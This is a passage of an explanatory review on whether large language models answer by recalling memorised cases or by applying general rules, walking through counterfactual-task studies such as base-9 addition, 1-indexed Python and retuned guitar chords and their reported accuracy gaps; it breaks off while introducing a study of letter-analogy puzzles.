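# Memorised cases or general rules: why language models do worse on counterfactual than on factual tasks

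## What is the difference between reasoning from cases and reasoning from rules?

Reasoning from cases means answering a new question by its similarity to earlier questions whose answers are known. Reasoning from rules means applying a procedure that works for every question of a kind, including questions unlike any seen before. Since about 2023, artificial intelligence researchers have been trying to find out which better describes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Telling the two apart requires unfamiliar questions, where a good method still works but memory does not. On the familiar questions in ordinary tests, a good memory and a good method produce the same answers.

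The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that tests that fail to separate memory from generalisation risk overstating what a model can safely do in use. According to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), it is still unclear whether rising scores come from better retrieval over ever larger training data or from better problem-solving.

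### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these networks as layers of small connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, adds one to the text, and repeats. Most leading models are transformers, a type of network whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

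In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set, such as examples of helpful replies or, in many of the experiments on this question, thousands of sums. After training, the weights stay fixed. The model has no copy of its training text to search, so memorised answers and learned methods are both in the same weights, and nobody can tell them apart by looking for stored text.

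The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It may contain in-context examples, which are solved problems of the same kind that can change the model's answer without changing its weights. It may also end with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", which leads many models to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), to write long chains of thought by default. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the first experiments on cases and rules had appeared.

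The obvious way to check for memorisation is to ask the model questions it has not seen, but it is hard to be sure that a question is new to a model trained on much of the web. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination. New benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, spread quickly to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) gives this copying as one reason developers struggle to keep them out of the next model's training text. One way to detect contamination is to hide part of a test question and check whether the model can restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that leading commercial models restore missing answer options from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, far more often than would be expected by chance.

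Even if none of a test's questions appeared in the training data, a model may still answer one by relying on a very similar question that did. To rule that out, a question has to be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data in some respect that the experimenter specifies. Sums with more digits than any sum in the training set are a standard example. The term means little without that specification, since longer sums still use the same ten digits and plus sign.

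### Definitions by behaviour

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) made this distinction testable in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. Suppose a model answers a question correctly. The experimenter removes the training examples most similar to the question, retrains the model, and asks the question again. If accuracy drops markedly, the model was doing case-based reasoning, because its correct answers depended on those examples. If accuracy holds up no matter which set of similar examples is removed, the model is probably doing rule-based reasoning.

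This definition covers only behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Hu and colleagues say they do not mean a program that retrieves similar cases from a database. The definition also applies to examples in the prompt, some of which the experimenter can hide. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on a kind of addition it could rarely do unaided, and found that examples differing from the question by one digit contributed more to its success than random examples did.

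In a fair test, the remaining data must still contain everything a learner would need to find the rule, including every token that appears in the test. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy would show only that the experimenter had removed necessary information.

Continued accuracy after training examples are removed is also weaker evidence of rule-following than it seems. The experimenter has to guess which examples the model depends on and may remove the wrong ones, or the model may have learned something equivalent in pretraining, which the experimenter does not control. Hu and colleagues had this problem with one pretrained model. It handled most of the removed region but lost accuracy on longer sums, and they declined to count it as a rule-follower.

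### The facts that a rule needs

Following a rule also takes some memory. To add 42 and 57 column by column, you have to know that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9, which the column method does not tell you. Hu and colleagues call these facts unit rules. A model that could produce 99 only because it had seen "42 + 57 = 99" would also have unit rules, but each would be an entire sum.

On their account, the two differ in whether the set of unit rules is finite and small enough for a reasonable training set to cover. Column addition easily meets this condition. Ten digits make 100 ordered pairs, and with the carrying procedure those 100 facts suffice for numbers of any length. Memorising whole sums takes 10,000 facts for numbers from 0 to 99 and ten billion for numbers of up to five digits, and the total grows without limit as the numbers get longer.

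There are many possibilities between reasoning purely from cases and reasoning purely from rules. A model might memorise all 10,000 sums of two-digit blocks and carry from block to block. It would pass the test of finiteness and could add numbers of any length, but it would have memorised a hundred times as many sums as a child who knows the single-digit table. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this range when they write that more basic unit rules mean less memorisation and a more pronounced reliance on rules. The question about any real model is therefore how much it relies on each.

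Memorisation is sometimes necessary. In English, "jump" becomes "jumped" by a rule that also covers new verbs, but the past tense of "go" has to be learned by heart. Linguists and cognitive scientists have long argued over whether applying rules and memorising exceptions need separate mechanisms or can arise in a single system. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that many realistic tasks require both abilities at once. Arithmetic addition, however, has no exceptions, which makes it convenient for testing whether a model has learned the rule.

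### One sum in two number systems

Only someone who controls a model's training can remove training examples. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the task instead, which works on any model. One of their examples is 27 + 62, first in base 10 and then in base 9.

In base 10 the columns of a number count ones, tens and hundreds, and the digits run from 0 to 9. In base 9 the columns count ones, nines and eighty-ones, and the digits run from 0 to 8. The procedure for adding is the same in both. One adds the digits in a column, and if the total reaches the base, one subtracts the base, writes down what is left and carries 1 to the next column.

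| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right column | 7 + 2 makes nine: write 9, carry nothing | 7 + 2 makes nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Next column | 2 + 6 makes eight: write 8 | 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Last carry | none | write 1 |
| Result | 89 | 100 |

Converting the numbers to base 10 confirms the result. In base 9, "27" stands for 2 × 9 + 7, or twenty-five, and "62" stands for 6 × 9 + 2, or fifty-six. Their sum is eighty-one, which is 9 × 9, written "100" in base 9.

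A pure reciter, a model that can only recall sums from ordinary text, would answer 89 in both bases, even though base 9 has no digit 9. A pure rule-follower would answer 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Other wrong answers can also be informative. For example, 80 would suggest that the model added the right column correctly in base 9 but forgot to carry, which is an error in following the rule rather than recitation.

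Some sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10, so the reciter gets them right by accident and they can't be used to distinguish it from a model that follows the rule. Hu and colleagues give the example of 236 + 321, which is 557 in both bases because no column reaches nine. Wu and colleagues excluded such sums from their tests in base 9 and other unusual bases. A correct answer of 100 is not conclusive either, because ordinary text contains some base-9 sums, though few, and a reciter with enough of them in its training data would pass.

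Wu and colleagues describe a task in general terms as a function *f* that takes an input *x* under a set of conditions *w* and returns an answer. Their test varies *w*, whereas conventional tests against memorisation vary *x* by presenting new sums. The default task uses the usual conditions. A counterfactual task changes one condition, so the procedure stays the same but the answers differ. The default–counterfactual gap is accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on the counterfactual task. With sums chosen as above, the pure reciter would have a gap of 100 percentage points and the pure rule-follower a gap of zero. The models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2023 generally fell between the two, and they concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

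The comparison assumes that the two versions are about equally hard. A rule-follower in base 9 needs a different set of single-digit facts, such as 7 + 2 = "10", or has to derive each one on the spot. Whether that alone could cause a gap in performance is disputed.

### Four meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has several uses in this literature, and Wu and colleagues call it an informal term. One use is for a task with changed rules, such as addition in base 9. Base-9 addition is valid arithmetic, and it is counterfactual only in the sense that most text assumes base 10.

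Premises can also be false. If all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, it follows that all corgis are plants, even though the conclusion is absurd. The rules of logic are the usual ones and only the content has changed, so the obstacle is what the model has learned about corgis. Wu and colleagues include such problems among their counterfactual tasks, but a separate name, false-premise reasoning, is useful because the source of the difficulty may be different.

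In the study of causes, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a single event had gone differently while the laws of the world stayed the same. For example, if a patient took a tablet and the headache went away, one can ask whether it would have gone away without the tablet. A model may be good or bad at such questions regardless of how well it works in base 9.

Finally there is counterfactual memorization, a measure that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced. It applies the causal question to training itself: how much worse would a model predict a text if that text had not been in its training data? For a text *x*,

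mem(*x*) = (average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*).

Zhang and colleagues estimated it by training 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents, and measuring how often each one predicted the next token correctly. An announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher, on average, than models that weren't. A routine notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because near-copies of it remained in the data and a model could predict it well without training on the notice itself. The measure therefore reflects dependence on one specific text, and a phrase that every model has learned from many sources scores low.

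The shared word "counterfactual" has already caused confusion. Hu and colleagues cite papers by Wu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that models do worse in counterfactual situations, but the paper by Zhang and colleagues does not measure this. From here on, "counterfactual task" means a task with changed rules, and "false-premise reasoning" means drawing conclusions from untrue premises. Causal questions and counterfactual memorization are separate subjects, although removing examples from the training data follows the same logic as the formula above.

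### Where evidence can come from

Testing models on changed tasks is the easiest way to collect evidence, because it requires no access to their training data. Wu and colleagues could test four commercial models without knowing how their makers had pretrained them. But a gap in performance may have causes other than memorisation. When the training text is available, researchers can count how often a number, phrase or type of problem occurs in it and check whether accuracy rises with the count, although frequent items may also be easier for other reasons. Removing examples and retraining the model gives stronger evidence about causes, but it is expensive, and most such experiments have used small models or a single narrow skill. Other researchers trace the computations inside a trained model to see whether they include something like a procedure for carrying digits.

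## How much worse do models do when the rules of a familiar task change?

Models often do much worse when the rules change, though the size of the drop varies a great deal. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, made no mistakes on a thousand two-digit sums in base 10, but got only 82.3% right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Wu and colleagues made this comparison on eleven tasks in 2023 and presented it at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024. They also tested GPT-4's predecessor GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, because Google had not released the largest. They tried some open models too, but those followed instructions so poorly that their output often contained no recognisable answer. All four commercial models are now obsolete, so the figures below don't describe current models.

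### One task in two worlds

Wu and colleagues call the conditions *w* of a task *f* its "world". In arithmetic, the world is the number base. In programming, it includes how a language numbers the items in a list. The default world is the set of conditions that applies to most examples of the task in ordinary text.

Each prompt has one part that gives the task and the question, and another that describes the world. The model's own version of the task is then

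*h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) = the answer *y* with the highest probability, given prompt(*f*, *x*) and prompt(*w*).

For addition, the base-9 and base-10 prompts differ only in the name of the base and the list of permitted digits. The experimenters compare *h* with the correct answers in both worlds to measure the default–counterfactual gap.

Wu and colleagues wanted the changed conditions to be rarer than the usual ones, but they did not try to guarantee that the training data lacked them. For example, base 9 appears in textbooks, indexing starts at 1 in several programming languages, and guitarists often retune their strings.

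### Checking that the model understood the change

A model that fails in base 9 may simply have overlooked the words "base-9". To test for this, Wu and colleagues paired each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also changes with the rules. In an example from their slides on the study, the model has to name the number that follows 78, which is 79 in base 10 but 80 in base 9, where 8 is the highest digit.

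The check for each base had 200 such questions. Half used numbers that end in the base's highest digit, where counting on requires a carry, and half used numbers that end in 0, where it does not. A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still get the numbers ending in 0 right, so it would score about 50% in base 9. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, both close to that level, while GPT-4 scored 90%. Claude then solved 0.2% of the base-9 sums and PaLM-2 2.2%, but because both did so poorly on the check, these results are weak evidence about whether either model could add in base 9.

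Wu and colleagues accept that a failed check makes the main result harder to interpret. They say the failure is still informative when the same model passes the check in the default world, as all four did in base 10, because the model then seems tied to the default even for simple counting. That is fair, but being tied to the default in this way is a different failure from being unable to carry out a procedure. GPT-3.5's result in base 8 is easier to interpret, because it passed 96.5% of the checks but solved 8.3% of the sums.

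The checks are harder for some tasks than for others. Wu and colleagues decided by intuition what counted as simpler. In a task about compass directions, the model only had to repeat the coordinates the prompt had just given for north, south, east and west, so a perfect score there is weaker evidence that the model understood the changed rules than a score of 90% on the base-9 check. The programming check involves running a line of code, which is a small version of the task itself.

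### The results for GPT-4

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for when GPT-4 was asked directly for the answer, and the second is for when the prompt included "Let's think step by step" or a similar request for a chain of thought. For tasks with several changed versions, the figure is their average unless the row names one version. The table omits the eleventh task, logic with false premises, because it raises separate questions.

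| Task | Changed condition | Default | Counterfactual | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 82.3 / 60.2 | 98.0 |
| | Base 9 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 23.4 / 38.6 | 90.0 |
| | Base 11 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 38.4 / 56.5 | 91.0 |
| | Base 16 | 100.0 / 98.2 | 63.0 / 74.0 | 100.0 |
| Running code | Lists count from 1 | 58.4 / 73.5 | 18.6 / 24.8 | 78.1 / 90.9 |
| Writing code | Lists count from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | As for running code |
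| Finding subject and verb | Five other word orders | 88.0 / 76.0 | 65.6 / 68.6 | 96.8 / 97.0 |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass rotated (three angles) | 79.0 / 98.0 | 20.7 / 15.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Drawing with code | Flipped or rotated | 82.0 / 86.0 | 56.3 / 50.0 | 81.0 / 91.0 |
| Guitar chords | Five other tunings | 47.5 / 42.5 | 12.3 / 17.3 | 94.4 / 100.0 |
| Ukulele chords | Four other tunings | 39.8 / 20.4 | 1.9 / 10.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
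| Notes of melodies | 20 other keys | 48.2 / 64.3 | 20.4 / 44.9 | 87.1 / 94.3 |
| Legal chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 73.8 / 87.8 | 50.0 / 53.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Card game SET | One rule inverted | 100.0 / 100.0 | 21.0 / 61.0 | 74.0 / 96.0 |

Every row has a gap, ranging from 7 points for word order with chain of thought to more than 80 for the rotated compass.

Later models do much better on small sums in other bases, but they still fail some arithmetic problems in those bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in every base of a small test. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition but on average left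 40% of base-7 multiplications unsolved. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues found that small reasoning models tended to reason too little about sums in unusual bases. Making the models begin with a word such as "Okay", which triggers longer and more self-critical reasoning, could raise their accuracy considerably.

### Programs that count from 1

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so item 1 of the list "a", "b", "c" is "b". Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that numbering in lists and strings starts at 1, so item 1 of the same list is "a". The prompt explained the change at length and gave more than a dozen examples.

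In one version of the task, GPT-4 had to predict what finished programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, would print. The experimenters removed each program's description and renamed its function "function" so that the model could not guess the output from the program's purpose. They kept only the 113 test cases whose output differs between Python and ThonPy. With chain of thought, accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy, although GPT-4 passed 90.9% of the simple checks, such as naming the fourth character of "qrstu".

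The changed index can affect a result indirectly. One of Wu and colleagues' examples sorts the words "ab" and "ba" by their character number 1. Python sorts by the second letter and puts "ba" first, while ThonPy sorts by the first letter and puts "ab" first. A model has to apply the new indexing when sorting, even though the task doesn't ask about list positions. Subtracting 1 from every index would not be enough, because ThonPy leaves dictionaries, Python's tables of labelled values, unchanged.

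On the 53 exercises whose standard solution breaks when lists count from 1, GPT-4 wrote a program that passed the tests on the first try in 82.5% of cases in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. On all 164 exercises the drop was smaller, from 87.4% to 68.2%, since many programs never use a list position. When only one of ten programs had to pass, accuracy on the 53 exercises rose to 93.3% in Python and 64.9% in ThonPy.

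With chain of thought, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude in running ThonPy programs fell to about 10% or less, but they also failed most of the ThonPy checks. GPT-3.5 passed 25.9% of these, compared with 94.1% of the checks in Python.

### Word order, space and drawings

English puts the subject before the verb and the object after it. Wu and colleagues rearranged 100 newspaper sentences into the other five possible orders and asked for the main verb and its subject. A sentence about Japan, for example, began "had just opened its doors japan to the world". On average, GPT-4 scored about 22 points lower on these orders than on normal English when it answered directly, and 7 points lower with chain of thought. The gap shrank partly because GPT-4 scored lower on normal English when it used chain of thought.

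This task provides the weakest evidence for a default advantage. Claude did slightly better in all five altered orders than in English, with or without chain of thought, and PaLM-2 did best when the verb came first. The claim that models "consistently" do worse in changed worlds is therefore true of GPT-4, but not of every model on every task.

For the spatial task, GPT-4 had to give coordinates for three objects in a room, such as a fridge on the west side and a microwave on the south side. In the default world, north is (0, −1), because most graphics software measures vertical position downwards from the top of the screen. The changed worlds swapped two directions, rotated the compass or shuffled all four directions. An answer was correct only if all three objects were in the right places relative to one another. Random placement would achieve this about one time in six.

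With chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 98% in the default world and 9% when north was swapped with south and east with west. A score below chance suggests a systematic error, such as placing the objects by the old compass. GPT-4 made these errors in the same answers in which it had correctly written out the new directions.

A drawing task showed another kind of failure. The models wrote code in Processing, a graphics language, to draw 100 everyday objects upright, upside down, or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The prompt forbade ready-made rotation functions. Human judges assessed the drawings after they were turned back to their normal position. With chain of thought, 86% of GPT-4's upright drawings passed, but only about half of the others did. GPT-4 drew some objects, such as a house and a penguin, upright when it should have turned them. It turned others correctly but drew them more simply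 or less well, and its cake and unicorn were hard to recognise.

The judges also noted which objects have a normal way up. Under a 90-degree rotation, GPT-4's score fell from 93.1% to 21.3% for those objects, but only from 76.2% to 69.8% for the rest. Much of the drop therefore came from failing to rotate objects that have a normal way up. Drawing quality also suffered, since accuracy fell even for objects that look acceptable in any orientation.

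### Music and games

For guitar and ukulele, the models had to give the finger positions for a chord. Retuning a string changes the right position on that string, but a player can still find the notes by counting frets, each of which raises the pitch by half a tone. GPT-4 named the notes on the first few frets of a retuned guitar almost perfectly, but without chain of thought it found only 12.3% of the chords, against 47.5% in standard tuning. Claude and PaLM-2 got so few chords right in standard tuning (10% at best on guitar) that comparing their scores in other tunings shows little.

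In the melody task, models had to name one of the first seven notes of a famous tune such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star". The default key was C major, and the changed versions moved the tune to 20 other keys. Chain of thought helped GPT-4 more in the unusual keys than in C major, so the performance gap between them shrank from 27.8 to 19.4 points.

In chess, the models judged whether a four-move opening was legal. In the changed version, knights and bishops started on each other's squares. Half of the 400 openings were legal only under the normal set-up and half only under the changed one. A model that applied the normal set-up to the changed game would have got every answer wrong, and a model that guessed would have got half right. With chain of thought, GPT-4 got 53.6% right in the changed version. It could always say where the pieces now started, but its judgements of which moves were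 legal were close to chance. This looks more like a procedure that breaks down when one of its starting facts changes, and fits neither pure recitation nor rule-following.

SET is a card game in which each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if, for each of these features, they are all alike or all different. Wu and colleagues inverted the rule for numbers, so that exactly two cards had to match, and kept the other rules. GPT-4 was shown a board of 12 cards and two cards of the set, and had to find the third. It always found it under the normal rule. Under the inverted rule, it found it 21% of the time when answering directly and 61% with chain of thought, the largest gain that chain of thought produced for GPT-4 in any of the changed tasks.

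### Common changes and small changes

If models rely on what they have seen often, they should do better on the more common variants of a task. When answering directly, all four models did better in number bases 8 and 16, which are standard in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which have few uses. They did worse in base 9 than in base 16 even though base 9 is closer to base 10.

Guitar tunings give a similar result. After standard tuning, GPT-4 did best on drop-D, scoring 25.8% with chain of thought. Drop-D lowers the thickest string from E to D and is popular in metal music. Swapping north and south, which gives the upward-pointing axis used in school geometry and some plotting software, usually hurt performance less than other changes to the compass. PaLM-2 improved from 84% to 95% with this swap.

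Wu and colleagues call this a "memorization-like effect", but they had no access to the training data and judged from general knowledge which conditions were common. Their ranking of number bases by how common they are is plausible. For guitar tunings or coordinate systems, someone would have to count how often each one appears.

Among the other tunings, GPT-4 tended to do better on those closer to the default. On the guitar it did worst when two strings had changed. When it answered directly, it scored 18.3% with one string raised a whole tone and 1.7% with two strings changed. But on the ukulele with chain of thought, it scored higher with two strings changed (10.2%) than with one string lowered a whole tone (2.8%).

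### Longer sums

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 sums of three- and four-digit numbers, with chain of thought. These are its scores in per cent:

| Digits in each number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

The gap widened in every base from two digits to four, growing from 24 points to 74 in base 16. With three digits the results were mixed, as the gaps for bases 8 and 9 had narrowed slightly. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, reasoning that longer sums are harder to work out but their answers are no harder to recall.

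GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised whole four-digit sums, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and it got 83.4% of a random selection right. It had more likely memorised the parts of base-10 addition, such as single-digit sums and carrying at ten, which rule-based reasoning also needs.

Errors that pile up from column to column would also widen the gap. Suppose a four-digit sum is like two two-digit sums in a row. GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit sums right in base 9, so it should get about 0.386 × 0.386, or 14.9%, of four-digit sums right. It got 14.6%. In base 16, the same estimate is 54.8% but the actual score was 9.1%, so something else must have lowered it. The widening gap is compatible with memorisation, but on its own it is not strong evidence for it.

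### Worked examples and chain of thought

Adding solved sums to the prompt made GPT-4 much more accurate. Each example showed the addition column by column, with the digit sums in the new base and an explanation of when to carry. Accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% with no examples to 48.1% with one, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8, one example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%.

Wu and colleagues stress that the examples did not fully close the gap. Going from eight examples to sixteen added only 2.6 points in base 9, and they doubt that more would have removed the rest. But the examples closed most of the original gap in base 9 and nearly all of it in base 8, without any change to the model's weights. Sixteen two-digit sums contain at most 32 of the 81 ordered pairs of base-9 digits, so GPT-4 cannot have copied every digit sum it needed. It could follow the column method in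 base 9 after seeing it done, though it mostly failed to without examples.

In bases 11 and 16, giving one example lowered accuracy. In base 11, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 25.7% and did not exceed its starting level until there were four examples. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letters these bases use as extra digits caused the drop, but they did not test this.

Asking for a chain of thought usually helped too, but it lowered some scores. When PaLM-2 wrote out its steps instead of answering directly, its accuracy on base-10 sums fell from 98.7% to 82.2%. GPT-4's score for ukulele chords in standard tuning fell from 39.8% to 20.4%, and GPT-3.5's score for finding the missing card in the ordinary game of SET fell from 73% to 37%.

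Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why telling a model to think step by step can lower its score. The instruction may lead the model to treat an easy question as a hard one. Or the model may have memorised which answers go with which questions without learning the steps between them, so that writing out the steps introduces errors. Memorisation could explain the results for PaLM-2's base-10 sums and for standard chord charts, since both are common on the web. It is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's drop from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8, unless the model had also memorised many base-8 sums.

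### Reasoning and reciting together

Scores in the default and changed worlds mostly rose and fell together, which would not have happened if the models had only recited. Chords that were easier for GPT-4 in standard tuning were also easier for it in other tunings. When GPT-4 had to find two missing cards in SET instead of one, its accuracy dropped from 100% to 24% under the normal rule and from 61% to 6% under the inverted rule. For most tasks, the models that did best in the default world also did best in the changed one.

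Because these correlations suggest that some of the ability carries over to counterfactual tasks, Wu and colleagues see reasoning and reciting as a continuum. They also think ordinary benchmarks remain useful, because a good default score predicts a better counterfactual score. The correlation doesn't show how much of a default score comes from the shared ability. A larger model may simply be better at both remembering and reasoning, and Wu and colleagues caution that the relationship need not be causal.

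The compass task is the main exception. With chain of thought, GPT-4 had the best default score on it and the largest drop, while PaLM-2 was the most robust. Differences in training data could explain this. Wu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which larger models relied more on their pretraining text when a task contradicted it.

GPT-4 could add in bases other than 10, but not reliably, and testing it only in base 10, where its score was perfect, would have missed this. It solved 82.3% of sums in base 8 and, with examples, 88.4% in base 9. MIT News, published by the university where most of the researchers worked, overstated the weakness in its July 2024 article *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated*, which says the results in other bases indicate "a lack of generalizable addition ability".

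The measured gaps could also be underestimates. Wu and colleagues point out that the models had probably seen some of the changed conditions in training, and that an unseen condition might produce a larger drop. In a few tasks, a model might also translate the question back into its familiar form, answer it from memory and then translate the answer. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues banned rotation functions in the drawing task. The objections on the other side are that some changed tasks are inherently harder and that people would do worse on them too.

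Wu and colleagues also respond to the objection that their result is trivial because models see the default version of a task far more often than any other. They agree that the gap resembles the familiar one in machine learning between performance on training data and on new data. But they argue that a good enough learner would form a general concept of addition from its examples and apply it under new conditions, much as physicists can work out what would happen in a universe with different laws. A model that had done this might be a little slower or less accurate in base 9. Greater exposure to the default version explains why there is some gap, but it gives no reason to expect a model to get three-quarters of two-digit sums wrong in base 9 when it has a perfect score in base 10 and can give the next number in base 9 nine times out of ten.

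## Does the drop show memorisation, or are the changed tasks simply harder?

A drop in accuracy is evidence of memorisation only if the changed task is about as hard as the usual one. Wu and colleagues make this a condition of their argument but concede that they could not always meet it, because there may be no objective measure of difficulty. For example, someone could object that base 11 has an extra digit to reason about, or that sums in base 9 have more digits on average. The model may also have misread the instruction, or lack a minor skill, such as counting, that only the changed task requires. And if people do just as badly when the rules change, the drop is not evidence of a weakness specific to language models.

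### Extra steps

In the melody task, the model names a note of a famous tune in an unusual key. The fifth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is the sixth step of the scale, which is A in C major and C in E flat major. Someone who remembers the tune as steps of a scale can name the note equally easily in either key. But many musicians first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it to the new key. This method is general and correct, but the extra step in E flat creates more chances for error.

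Wu and colleagues raise this objection too. They answer that the prompt doesn't require a model to recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, so a model that does this may have tied the tune to that key. That may be true, but anyone has to learn a tune by heart in some form, and the model could still be using a general rule to transpose it.

If GPT-4 recalled the tune in C major and then transposed it, its accuracy in new keys should be roughly its accuracy in C major multiplied by its accuracy at transposing. With chain of thought, it scored 64.3% in C major, and in the comprehension check it found the right step of the new scale 94.3% of the time. Multiplying these gives a predicted accuracy of 60.6%, but GPT-4 scored only 44.9%. On this estimate, the extra step explains about 4 points of a 19-point gap. The estimate is rough, because the check may be easier than the transposing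 that the task requires. A better test would be to give the model the tune in C major and ask it only to transpose it. If its accuracy were near 70%, the extra step would account for the whole gap, since 70% of 64.3% is about 45%.

### Two bases of equal difficulty

Addition is about equally hard in base 8 and base 9. Column addition needs 64 single-digit facts in base 8 and 81 in base 9, both fewer than the 100 in base 10. A random pair of digits produces a carry about 44% of the time in either base. Because Wu and colleagues left out sums with the same answer as in base 10, every test sum in bases 8 and 9 had at least one carry. Yet GPT-4, answering directly, scored 59 points higher in base 8, the more common of the two. It also scored higher in base 16 than in base 9, which is even harder to explain by difficulty, since base 16 needs 256 facts and uses six letters as digits.

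Exposure can explain this ranking, but difficulty in the ordinary sense can't. Text about computing contains solved sums in base 8, which a model could recall, and explanations of how base 8 works, from which it could learn the procedure. To separate these two effects of exposure, researchers would have to compare a model's accuracy on base-8 sums that occur in its training text with its accuracy on those that don't.

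### Noticing the change and working it through

The comprehension checks can distinguish a model that overlooked the changed rule from one that understood it but still gave the familiar answer. However, a model that passes a check may still be unable to apply the changed rule throughout a longer calculation.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, divided counterfactual reasoning into four stages and tested each one separately. In one example, a student from a poor family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam, and the model must say what the score would have been with tutoring. It first identifies the variables (tutoring, family income, study time and score). It then draws a graph of which variable affects which, and identifies what the question changes. Finally it works out the consequences, here nine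 hours of study and a score of 85. At every stage the experimenters supplied the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that an early mistake could not cause a later one.

They applied this scheme to 11 datasets, including the number-base problems of Wu and colleagues. The seven models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Most F1 scores for drawing the graph were above 90 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed and wrongly added items), and the models were generally good at spotting the change. The models did worse at working out the consequences and at identifying the variables, especially intermediate ones that the text did not state. In the last stage of the number-base problems, GPT-5 scored 82.7, Gemini 65.4 and Llama 52.4.

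These results are evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause, at least for this generation of models, which mostly identified the change but failed to work out its consequences. Help with the later reasoning also raised scores more than help with the variables. On a set of everyday "what if" questions, tools that picked out the stated variables raised GPT-5's final score by 1.8 points, while prompts for more structured reasoning raised it by 6.2. But Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the last stage is hard because models rely on familiar cases, because their scores for the unchanged situation measure how well a model identifies the values in a description, not how well it calculates a result.

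### GPT-3 and the letter puzzles

The longest dispute about missing skills concerns a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The answer i j k e is also defensible under the rule "replace the last letter with e", but researchers usually count it as wrong because that rule is less abstract.

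Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles of this kind and several other analogy tests to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to people. GPT-3 matched or surpassed the people in most settings, and it did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter puzzle. Webb and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. Soon after the study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied that GPT-3 did poorly when they shuffled the alphabet or used larger steps between letters.

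In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) repeated the test more systematically and also gave it to people. They made seven alphabets with 2 letters moved to different places, and seven each with 5, 10 and 20 moved. They wrote 420 problems for each of these four groups and another 420 for the ordinary alphabet. They also made two "alphabets" of ten symbols that are not letters. The prompt always printed the alphabet in use, even when it was the ordinary one.

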